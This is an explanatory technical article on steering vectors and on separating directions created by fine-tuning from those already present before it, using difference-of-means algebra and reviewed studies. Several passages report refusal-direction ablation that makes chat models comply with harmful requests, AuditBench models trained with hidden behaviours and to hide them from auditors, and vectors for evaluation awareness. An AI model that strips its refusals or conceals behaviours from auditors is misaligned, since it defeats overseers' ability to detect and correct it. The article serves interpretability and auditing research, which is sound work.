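# Steering vectors from one model checkpoint: separating what fine-tuning changed from what was already there

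## Steering vectors, fine-tuning and the question of what training changed

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. For example, one vector makes a chat model agree with whatever its user proposes, and another makes it refuse harmless requests. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Researchers usually compute the vector from the internal states of the model they want to steer, and that model has often been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller and more specific set of data. From the fine-tuned model alone, researchers cannot tell whether fine-tuning created the vector's direction or whether it was already there.

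### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for each possible next token. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many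 of these studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

Each layer adds its output to a shared sum, and a researcher can add a vector to that sum too. If the researcher does this at layer 13, all later layers compute on the altered sum, just as if an earlier layer had produced it. This is useful only if directions in the space mean something. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions. The paper needs the hypothesis to hold only often enough for interventions to work.

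### Training in steps

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it to do so on example conversations, in a chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the data contain the desired output and training makes that output more likely.

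Preference-based methods start from judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on those judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. Other reinforcement learning methods use a program to determine the reward, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

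These steps can change all the weights, or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$. Removing the adapter $BA$ restores the earlier model.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this sequence. The reference model is the checkpoint from before the training step under study, and the updated model is the checkpoint from after it. The reference model doesn't have to be a base model. If someone trains a finished chat model to give bad medical advice, the chat model is the reference model.

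*Olmo 3* (2025) releases every stage and checkpoint of its models' development. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several models with checkpoints from each training stage, including OLMo-3-7B, which has a base model, SFT and DPO checkpoints, and a final Instruct version. Qwen 3 32B, however, has no released base model, as *Olmo 3* notes, so outsiders cannot compare it with its own starting point.

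### Building a direction, adding it, reading it and removing it

The simplest recipe needs two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activation for a prompt such as "hate" from the activation for a prompt such as "love" and uses the difference as the steering vector. A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and differs only in the final answer letter, which selects the behaviour of interest in one copy and its opposite in the other. The vector for layer $L$ is

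$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $p$ the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two answers, and $a_L$ the activation at the answer letter. This equals the mean activation on the positive examples minus the mean on the negative ones, hence the name difference of means.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging works because variation unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. Any systematic difference between the two sets remains, whether or not it is wanted. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect often depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", although they had balanced the letters in the data. For many of the behaviours that were hard to steer, the vector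 had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

To steer the model, the researcher replaces each activation $a$ with $a + \lambda v$ during generation, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative value reverses the direction. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat about eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13, the model called it a great idea, and with the vector subtracted, it warned about sugar and fat. Steering was less consistent on multiple-choice questions. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the answer matching that behavior from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the corresponding probability, from 0.63 to 0.60.

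The same direction can serve as a probe, which only reads. The researcher leaves the activations alone and measures how far each one points along $v$. When Panickssery and colleagues did this with a refusal vector, phrases like "I cannot help" scored positive and phrases describing the harmful act scored negative. A common measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

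which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. It ignores length. In spaces this large two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so a value that looks modest can be far above chance.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers had a cosine of 0.46 with a probe trained to tell the same two groups apart. Chance is about 0.02 in that space, which has 2,048 dimensions. The difference of means joins the centres of the two groups, while the probe also accounts for how the examples scatter around those centres. Two reasonable methods therefore give different "refusal directions" even within one model, so a comparison between models has to use the same method for each.

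*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) studies directions that detect a concept very well but consistently suppress it when added to the model's activations.

Ablation removes a direction from the activations instead of adding it. For a direction $\hat r$ of length 1, it replaces each activation $a$ with $a - (\hat r \cdot a)\,\hat r$, which has no component along $\hat r$. When Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this at every layer and token in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to comply. If ablating a direction removes a behaviour and the rest of the model's output stays coherent, the behaviour depends on that direction.

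### Controlling a model and explaining its training

Every activation in the formula for $v_L$ comes from one model, so $v_L$ is a single-checkpoint vector. Steering studies typically extract a direction this way, separately in each target model, according to *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026). Whether a single-checkpoint vector is good enough depends on what it is used for.

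If the purpose is to control the updated model, it does not matter whether fine-tuning created the direction or it was already there. Ostermann and colleagues count steering as a form of model adaptation because they define adaptation by whether a method reliably changes behaviour to meet new requirements, and treat the mechanism as secondary.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigator, itself a language model, audited each one and tried to identify its hidden behaviour. One of the investigator's tools returned a normal answer and a steered answer side by side. The researchers computed the steering vectors separately for each audited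 model, at layer 40, because the same contrasting prompts produce different activation differences under different weights. Some vectors came from contrasting honest responses with deceptive ones, and others from contrasting openings that tend to draw out a confession with bland openings.

The right test for such a vector is whether it helps the investigator, and the honesty vector did not help. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 22.3% of runs with the vector, against 35.5% with ordinary chat access alone. Steered models often produced false confessions, which led the investigator to pursue faults the models did not have. This result concerns control of the model's behaviour, and it holds regardless of how the honesty direction arose.

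An honesty vector from one of these models would not by itself support a claim about what training changed. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct could presumably tell honest from deceptive answers before anyone implanted a behaviour in it, so the extraction method would produce an honesty vector even if the implanting had changed nothing related to honesty. The vectors do vary between models, which suggests that training changed something. To find out what changed and by how much, one would have to run the same prompts through Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compare the results. Sheshadri and colleagues did not need this comparison because they had done the training themselves and already knew what it was meant to instil. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, also distinguishes a contrast within one model from a difference between two models.

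The faulty inference runs like this:

1. Someone fine-tuned the model.
2. A direction in the fine-tuned model controls the behaviour.
3. Therefore fine-tuning created the direction.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 2 Chat on a few thousand recipes, and a researcher then extracts a sycophancy vector that very likely still works. Nobody would attribute the vector to the recipes, because Panickssery and colleagues extracted such a vector from the model without that training. The error is obvious only because recipes have nothing to do with sycophancy. If the developer had trained on flattering conversations, the argument would have the same gap, but far fewer readers would notice it. Ablation can show that the fine-tuned model depends on the direction, but not whether the model already did before fine-tuning.

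### Four things that could be true

Suppose the researcher has found a direction in the updated model that produces the behaviour when added. At least four histories fit that result, and they differ in the results the same tests would give on the reference model.

| What happened to the direction | What the same tests find in the reference model |
|---|---|
| It was there and stayed unchanged | The same direction, as active and as effective as afterwards |
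| It was there and training strengthened it | The same direction, but less active on ordinary inputs, or with less effect |
| It was there and training put it to a new use | The same direction, but adding it does not produce the behaviour |
| It is new | No such direction |

Some evidence suggests that directions can survive training more or less intact. Panickssery and colleagues also extracted vectors from the Llama 2 base model, and these steered the chat model too, especially when they came from layers 10 to 15.

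The clearest case of fine-tuning putting an existing direction to new use is backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops ("Wait") and tries another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took text written by a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B and ran it through both that model and the base model. They computed a vector from each model's activations on tokens shortly before a backtracking event. The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector induced it in the base model. So the base model already had the direction, and reasoning training added the backtracking response to it. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above chance but well short of 1, so training may also have changed the direction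 somewhat. Ward and colleagues tested one reasoning model and think the direction is only one part of the mechanism.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, suspect that something similar happens in much LoRA fine-tuning. They took the keys and values that a fine-tuned model stored while processing a prompt, which later tokens look up, and copied them into the model it was fine-tuned from. The original model then took on habits such as always answering in German, but skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer. They suggest that, for the behaviours that did transfer, fine-tuning may act like learned steering, switching on something the model could already express.

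*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can also add a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the old features intact. The proof rules out the claim that fine-tuning only ever reuses existing features, but it covers only small two-layer networks and doesn't show how often large language models acquire new directions.

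All four descriptions are relative to a training step, so "pre-existing" means existing before a particular step. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how much the choice of step matters. It studies "caving", where a model drops a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and follows the attention heads behind it (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) through successive checkpoints. In multiple-choice tests, the heads were already present after pretraining in most of the models, and most base models caved in plain text. Base models seldom caved in chat format, largely because they seldom answered correctly to begin with. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of them containing a hint, raised its caving in chat format to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. The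 final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

These heads existed before instruction tuning and became active in chat format after it. They were already in use before the last reinforcement learning stage, which strengthened them. The word "base" is ambiguous in the same way, because Gupta and colleagues use it for a pretrained model, while Loos and Eberle use it for an instruction-tuned model that has not yet had their LoRA training. A behaviour that Loos and Eberle's "base" model can already express may therefore be a product of instruction tuning.

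## What a vector from one checkpoint contains

Take an input text $x$ and fix one layer and one token. The reference model computes the activation $h_0(x)$ there, and the updated model computes $h_1(x)$. The model difference is $d(x) = h_1(x) - h_0(x)$, so

$$h_1(x) = h_0(x) + d(x).$$

This holds for any two models whose activations have the same number of dimensions, whatever the training did. It becomes useful when a researcher averages it over target inputs, which have the property of interest (say, harmful requests), and over control inputs, which lack it (harmless requests). Running both sets through both models gives four averages. In the table below, a bar marks an average, $T$ is the target inputs and $C$ is the control inputs.

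| | Target inputs | Control inputs | Target minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | $\bar h_0(T)$ | $\bar h_0(C)$ | $v_0$ |
| Updated model | $\bar h_1(T)$ | $\bar h_1(C)$ | $v_1$ |
| Updated minus reference | $\bar d(T)$ | $\bar d(C)$ | $D$ |

The single-checkpoint vector is $v_1$. The same recipe gives $v_0$ in the reference model. The bottom right cell is the difference-in-differences, $D$, and subtracting down the last column gives the same result as subtracting across the last row. Therefore

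$$v_1 = v_0 + D, \qquad D = \bar d(T) - \bar d(C).$$

A researcher who has only the updated model can fill in only the middle row, which determines $v_1$ but not its two parts, $v_0$ and $D$. For any vector $u$, setting $v_0 = u$ and $D = v_1 - u$ fits the data perfectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means 4,096 known numbers and 8,192 unknown ones. More prompts make $v_1$ more precise, but only information about the reference model can add a second equation.

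$D$ is itself a contrast, so it does not show which inputs training affected. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer harmless questions more warmly, and its activations on harmful requests do not change. $D$ is then the shift on harmless questions with its sign reversed, so it would be wrong to describe it as "what training did to harmful requests."

### The uniform shift

If training adds the same vector $s$ to the activation on every input, $s$ appears in both of the updated model's averages and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. So $v_1$ equals $v_0$, even if $s$ is a hundred times as long as $v_0$.

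Such shifts do occur. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran ordinary web text through each model and its reference model and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The averages indicated the topic of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added an average difference to the financial-advice model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about high-growth stocks.

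The part of such a shift that is equally present on target and control inputs does not appear in $v_1$, but the shift can still affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues ran fine-tuned models on their own training data and replaced the part of each activation along the shift with the reference model's value. Prediction got worse in all three models they tested. So even $D = 0$ would not mean that training had no effect. For example, a model that has become reckless on every topic may show no contrast between finance and history questions.

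It is less clear how common large uniform shifts are after ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and that mixing unrelated text into narrow training data removed most of the trace that narrow training leaves. Nakamura compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families and found that a shift common to harmful and harmless requests dominated the plain model difference. The two results are compatible because a shift can be large without revealing any topic.

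### First example: a small change beside a large shift

Three dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Target inputs | Control inputs | Target minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | $v_0$ = (2, 0, 0) |
| Updated model | (2, 4, 0.5) | (0, 4, 0) | $v_1$ = (2, 0, 0.5) |
| Updated minus reference | (0, 3, 0.5) | (0, 3, 0) | $D$ = (0, 0, 0.5) |

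The first coordinate separated target from control inputs equally well before and after training. Training raised the second coordinate by 3 on all inputs (the uniform shift) and the third by 0.5 on target inputs only.

Training added only the third coordinate of $v_1$, which accounts for about 6% of the vector's squared length. Someone with only the updated model may attribute the whole vector, of length 2.06, to training.

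Having both models does not help much if the researcher looks only at target inputs. The model difference there is (0, 3, 0.5), and its cosine similarity with $D$ is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} \times 0.5} \approx 0.16.$$

The uniform shift makes up 97% of that vector's squared length, so the researcher would be studying mostly the shift.

The cosine between $v_0$ and $v_1$ is 0.97, so training left the direction roughly unchanged, but the remaining difference could still matter. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found measurable change despite high cosines. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on four separate tasks and compared activations on the same text before and after. The average cosine never fell below 0.96. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network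 that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The cosine measured on those features fell as low as 0.557.

The lower figure probably overstates the change somewhat. Chopra used an existing dictionary trained on the original model, and it turns features on at a threshold, so a small change near that threshold can turn a feature on or off. The higher figure can understate the change, because a large component shared by all activations keeps their cosine similarity high even when the rest changes.

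### Second example: a direction that doubles

Now let $v_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_1 = (2, 0, 0)$. Training doubled the separation between target and control inputs, so $D = (1, 0, 0)$. The cosine between any two of the three vectors is 1.

The cosine between $v_0$ and $v_1$ would also be 1 if training had left the vector unchanged. The cosine between $D$ and $v_1$ would also be 1 if the direction were completely new, since $v_0$ would then be zero and $D$ would equal $v_1$. If the reference model has only a faint trace of the direction, such as $v_0 = (0.01, 0, 0)$, all the cosines are still 1, although training has made the separation 200 times as large. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish a strengthened direction from a new one by cosine similarity alone, and also have to report lengths and projections.

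One way to do so is to split $D$ into a part along $v_0$ and a perpendicular remainder $D_\perp$:

$$v_1 = (1 + \alpha)\,v_0 + D_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D \cdot v_0}{\lVert v_0 \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much training stretched the old direction, and $D_\perp$ is the component that training added at right angles to it. If $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0, training weakened the old direction.

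| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of $v_0$ and $v_1$ | 0.97 | 1 |
| Cosine of $D$ and $v_1$ | 0.24 | 1 |
| Length of $D$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stretch $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 |
| Length of $D_\perp$ | 0.5 | 0 |

The second model changed twice as much as the first when measured by the length of $D$, even though it changed less when measured by the cosine between $v_0$ and $v_1$. If $v_0$ is close to zero, $\alpha$ becomes unstable, and it is better to report the lengths instead.

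Stretching also happens in practice. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses four quantities to track how a network's features change during fine-tuning: the distance between the old and new feature vectors, the new vector's length, their dot product and their cosine. The distance alone does not fully describe the change. Under mild adaptation, the features stretch slightly along their original direction, which moves clusters of examples further apart.

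Comparing the lengths of $v_0$ and $v_1$ also needs care, because most current models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer receives it. If training doubled every activation at some layer, $v_1$ would be twice as long as $v_0$, but the next layer would receive the same input as before. It makes more sense to measure each vector's length relative to the typical length of an activation or to the spread of the examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, does the second, dividing the distance between the two group averages by the spread of the examples along the line that joins them. Within one model, behaviours that scored higher on this index were easier to steer.

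### Why successful steering does not settle the matter

If a researcher adds $v_1$ to the updated model and the behaviour appears, $v_1$ has an effect there. But the result also depends on all the computation that follows, which training may have changed.

Let $z$ be a number that measures the behaviour in the output, such as the log-odds of refusing rather than complying. For a small steering strength $\lambda$, the change in $z$ is approximately

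$$\Delta z \approx \lambda\, g_1 \cdot v_1 = \lambda\,(g_1 \cdot v_0 + g_1 \cdot D),$$

where $g_1$ lists how sensitive $z$ is to each coordinate of the activation in the updated model. The rest of the network determines $g_1$. In the first example, suppose $g_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Steering raises $z$ by 2, and all of that comes from $v_0$, the old part. Now suppose $g_1 = (0, 0, 4)$. Steering again raises $z$ by 2, but this time all of it comes from $D$. The vector and the effect are the same in both cases, and the histories are opposite.

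Training can also leave the vector unchanged and change only how sensitive the rest of the network is to it, roughly as reasoning training did with the backtracking direction. So training can change any one of three things without changing the other two, namely the vector's direction, how strongly it separates the inputs, and how the rest of the network responds to it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured something like all three for one property in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a difference of means from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They did this at four stages of two Olmo 3 models: base, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think.

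- **Direction.** The vectors from the three later stages were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's vector was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.
- **Strength.** The vector already separated test questions from ordinary user requests in the base models. It did so better after SFT and then changed little.
- **Use.** Steering made the models remark more often that someone was testing them. In the 7B model this effect grew from stage to stage. In the 32B model it was largest in the base model, dropped after SFT, stayed about the same through DPO and rose again in Think. The paper's abstract reports growth at every stage, but its plots show this only for the 7B model.

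From SFT to Think, the vector's direction hardly changed, but its steering effect did. Heidari and colleagues rescaled each vector to the average length of the model's activations, so differences in vector length cannot explain this. Changes elsewhere in the network are the most likely explanation, although reasoning models also write more text in which such a remark could appear. The cosine of 0.998 may also overstate the similarity between vectors, because all stages used the same 16 pairs, and any quirk of those prompts affects every vector and raises the cosines.

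Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to compare what the models represent with what they answer. For statements containing a negation, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not match this information. Post-training corrected this mismatch. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes also did well in every model, but post-training made the answers worse on average.

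These probes are weaker evidence about $D$ than they may seem, because Laubrock trained a new probe for each model. A high score shows that the information is there, but not that it lies along the same direction in each model. When Laubrock combined layers from different checkpoints in the authorship task, the weights responsible for the change in use were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, those weights affected the activations at the tokens after the text, where the model prepares its answer, but not the activations at the text itself. A vector from one token can therefore miss a change that happens at the same layer a few tokens later.

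Even within one model, successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that the output is insensitive to many directions, at least for small changes, so adding any of these to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by adding random perpendicular vectors, and the steered text hardly changed on average. Vectors from two unrelated extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

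The mathematical point is sound, but the second experiment is weaker support for it. The two vectors' effects would also look similar if neither steered the model much, which is a natural suspicion when the vectors point in partly opposite directions. For a single-checkpoint vector, the argument means that $D$ could be real but have no effect on the behaviour, or that $v_0$ could be the part with no effect, and steering with $v_1$ cannot distinguish these cases.

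A bigger effect is also not better evidence that a direction is the one the model normally uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study experiments that copy part of an activation from one input into another. In a small Qwen model, copying a single learned direction moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as copying the whole activation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Their learned directions had such large effects mostly because the training objective rewarded them.

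A difference of means has no such objective, so nothing inflates it in that way. But the addition rule still applies to $v_0$ and $D$, so $D$ can have a larger effect than $v_1$ if $v_0$ counteracts $D$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute that reading of the results.

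### What subtracting two models assumes

Getting $D$ requires the reference model and a subtraction, and the subtraction means something only under certain conditions.

Both models must process identical text, and the researcher must record the activation at the same token. If the updated model gets a text $x'$ and the reference model gets $x$, the result is

$$h_1(x') - h_0(x) = \big[h_1(x') - h_1(x)\big] + d(x).$$

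The bracketed term is the effect of the different text within one model, and training does not contribute to it. This term easily appears when each model writes its own answer and the researcher records activations on those answers.

Chat models normally get prompts in the chat format and base models get plain text, so their inputs differ even when the prompt is the same. Nakamura, whose four-variant protocol separates formatting from alignment, gave the base models the chat format too. This makes the inputs identical, but only the updated model has learned the format, and part of $d(x)$ reflects that learning. That part cancels out of $D$ only if it is the same for target and control inputs.

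The two models must also use comparable coordinates. Subtracting their vectors makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in both models, which a transformer's design does not guarantee. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a model that computes the same function. For example, swapping the first two coordinates turns $v_0 = (2, 0, 0)$ into $v_1 = (0, 2, 0)$. The cosine between these vectors is 0 and their difference $D = (-2, 2, 0)$ is longer than $v_0$, even though the two models behave identically.

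Comparing activations directly can be seriously misleading when the models were pretrained separately. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares two image models of the same width with different pretraining data, and finds extremely low cosine similarities between their activations until it fits a rotation that maps one model's activations to the other's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that small language models trained from different random starting points differ mainly by such a rotation, and that the same is true of checkpoints within one training run.

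Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, so the coordinates have much less opportunity to drift. Chopra's cosines of 0.96 and above are fairly good evidence that the coordinates still correspond, though poor evidence that nothing changed. If the coordinates do not correspond, a researcher can fit a rotation before subtracting, but this may also remove part of the change that training made.

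Rescaling the activations matters less. Standardising each model's activations by their own variation puts the two models in slightly different units. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), using each model's own units instead of the base model's changed the cosines by at most 0.025.

Finally, there must be enough samples, because $D$ is often a small difference between large, noisy averages. Braun measured how quickly a single-checkpoint vector stabilises as pairs are added, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 behaviours. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. That is accurate enough for many uses of $v_1$, but it may not be for computing $D$. A vector whose cosine with the true direction is 0.95 is off by about a third of its length, and $D$ in the first example is only a quarter as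 long as $v_0$, so the error could be longer than $D$.

Running the same texts through both models makes the estimate of $D$ much more accurate, because most of the noise is common to both and cancels. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and there are 200 target and 200 control texts. If $v_1$ has length 20, its estimate typically has a cosine of 0.95 with the true vector. If $D$ has length 2, the typical cosine is only 0.22 when the models process different texts. It rises to 0.84 when they process the same texts and the difference between their activations has a standard deviation of 0.2 per dimension.

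Noise also makes vectors estimated from small samples look longer than they are. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the number of examples grew. A researcher who estimates $v_0$ from 50 examples and $v_1$ from 500 could mistake this shrinkage for a sign that training weakened the direction. Even a precise $D$ describes only one training run, and a second run on the same data may produce a different $D$.

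## Extracting the same direction before and after training

A researcher with both checkpoints can run the same extraction recipe on each to get $v_0$ and $v_1$, and usually starts by measuring their cosine similarity. The researcher can also swap the vectors, for example by adding the reference model's vector to the updated model. A vector transfers if it has its usual effect in the model it did not come from. The results depend heavily on the behaviour. Post-training leaves some directions almost unchanged, while others look quite different.

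### Truthfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and each chat-format token after the instruction. From these candidates they kept the vector that best removed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, with little effect on other output. When they added the vector to Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

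They also projected the base models' activations onto the chat models' directions. Harmful and harmless prompts separated along these directions much as they did in the chat models. This 2024 result suggested that chat training had used a distinction already present in the base models.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, instead extracted a new direction in each checkpoint. They mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and Tulu 3 SFT, which another group made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning.

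Each model's truthfulness vector was the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements, which were simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The vectors were very similar in all three models. A probe built from the base model's vector classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe did, with a gap of less than 4 percentage points on each of six datasets.

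The vectors also transferred from the base model to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues asked the models to label statements TRUE or FALSE and used the vectors to flip the answers. They scored each vector by the fraction of the largest possible probability shift it achieved. In the Instruct model, the base model's vector scored between 0.66 and 0.90 and the model's own vector between 0.62 and 0.88, and the two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset. Post-training seems to have changed little about this direction or the model's response to it.

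The results for refusal were different. The base model's refusal vector had a very low cosine similarity with the refusal vectors from both fine-tuned models, and it mostly failed to control the Instruct model. The table gives the share of responses that open with a refusal phrase such as "I can't".

| Instruct model | Harmful prompts, no steering | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless prompts, no steering | Own vector added | Base vector added |
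|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the Instruct model's refusal direction completely removes refusal of harmful prompts, while ablating the base model's direction barely reduces it. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use afterwards. The small Qwen model fits this conclusion less well than they suggest, since ablating the direction from its base model removes most refusals.

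### Why both refusal results can hold

Arditi and colleagues asked whether base activations separate along the chat model's direction. Du and colleagues asked whether the base model's largest separation points the same way as the chat model's, and whether it controls the chat model. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $v_0$ and $v_1$, and let $\hat v_1$ be $v_1$ rescaled to length 1. Along the chat model's direction, the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are

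$$\hat v_1 \cdot v_0 = \lVert v_0 \rVert \cos\theta$$

apart. Suppose $v_0$ has length 10 and the cosine is only 0.2. The averages are then 2 apart. If the base model's activations scatter along $\hat v_1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, this is four standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the averages sorts about 98% of prompts correctly. A projection can therefore separate the prompts very well although the two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

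Now suppose the researcher ablates the base model's direction from the chat model at the layer where $v_1$ comes from. The chat model's separation along its own direction shrinks from $\lVert v_1 \rVert$ to

$$\lVert v_1 \rVert\,(1 - \cos^2\theta).$$

Ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with the refusal direction leaves 96% of the refusal component in place, so the model should go on refusing. Even at a cosine of 0.74, 45% remains. This makes ablation a strict test of whether two directions match. Adding a vector is a looser test, because a vector that is only partly aligned with the refusal direction still pushes the activation along it.

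When Du and colleagues added the Tulu refusal vector to Meta's Instruct model, the model refused 98% of harmless prompts, nearly as many as with its own vector. But when they ablated the Tulu vector, the model still refused 36% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% when they ablated its own. Meta's model did not go through Tulu SFT, so two separate post-training efforts produced refusal vectors that are at least partly interchangeable.

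The Qwen results show the reverse pattern. Ablating the base direction works well, but adding the base vector works poorly. Vector length could explain this, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, whereas ablation depends only on direction. A base vector that points roughly the right way but is too short would produce this pattern. Ablation might also have damaged such a small model enough to disrupt its refusals, and counting refusal phrases cannot rule this out.

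Several other features of the experiment could make the refusal directions look more different than they are:

- **Prompt format.** The Instruct models received their official chat format. The Llama base model received plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, so part of the difference between its vector and the Instruct model's may come from the text. The Qwen base model received essentially the same format as its chat version. Gemma's base model received a near copy, however, and its vector still transferred badly, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
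- **Token position.** For each model, Du and colleagues picked the layer and token where the vector worked best. In Llama this was the fourth token from the end for the base model and the last token for Instruct.
- **Too little refusal to work with.** The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and ablating its own direction lowered this to 17%. A procedure that picks the vector with the greatest effect on refusal has little to go on in such a model.

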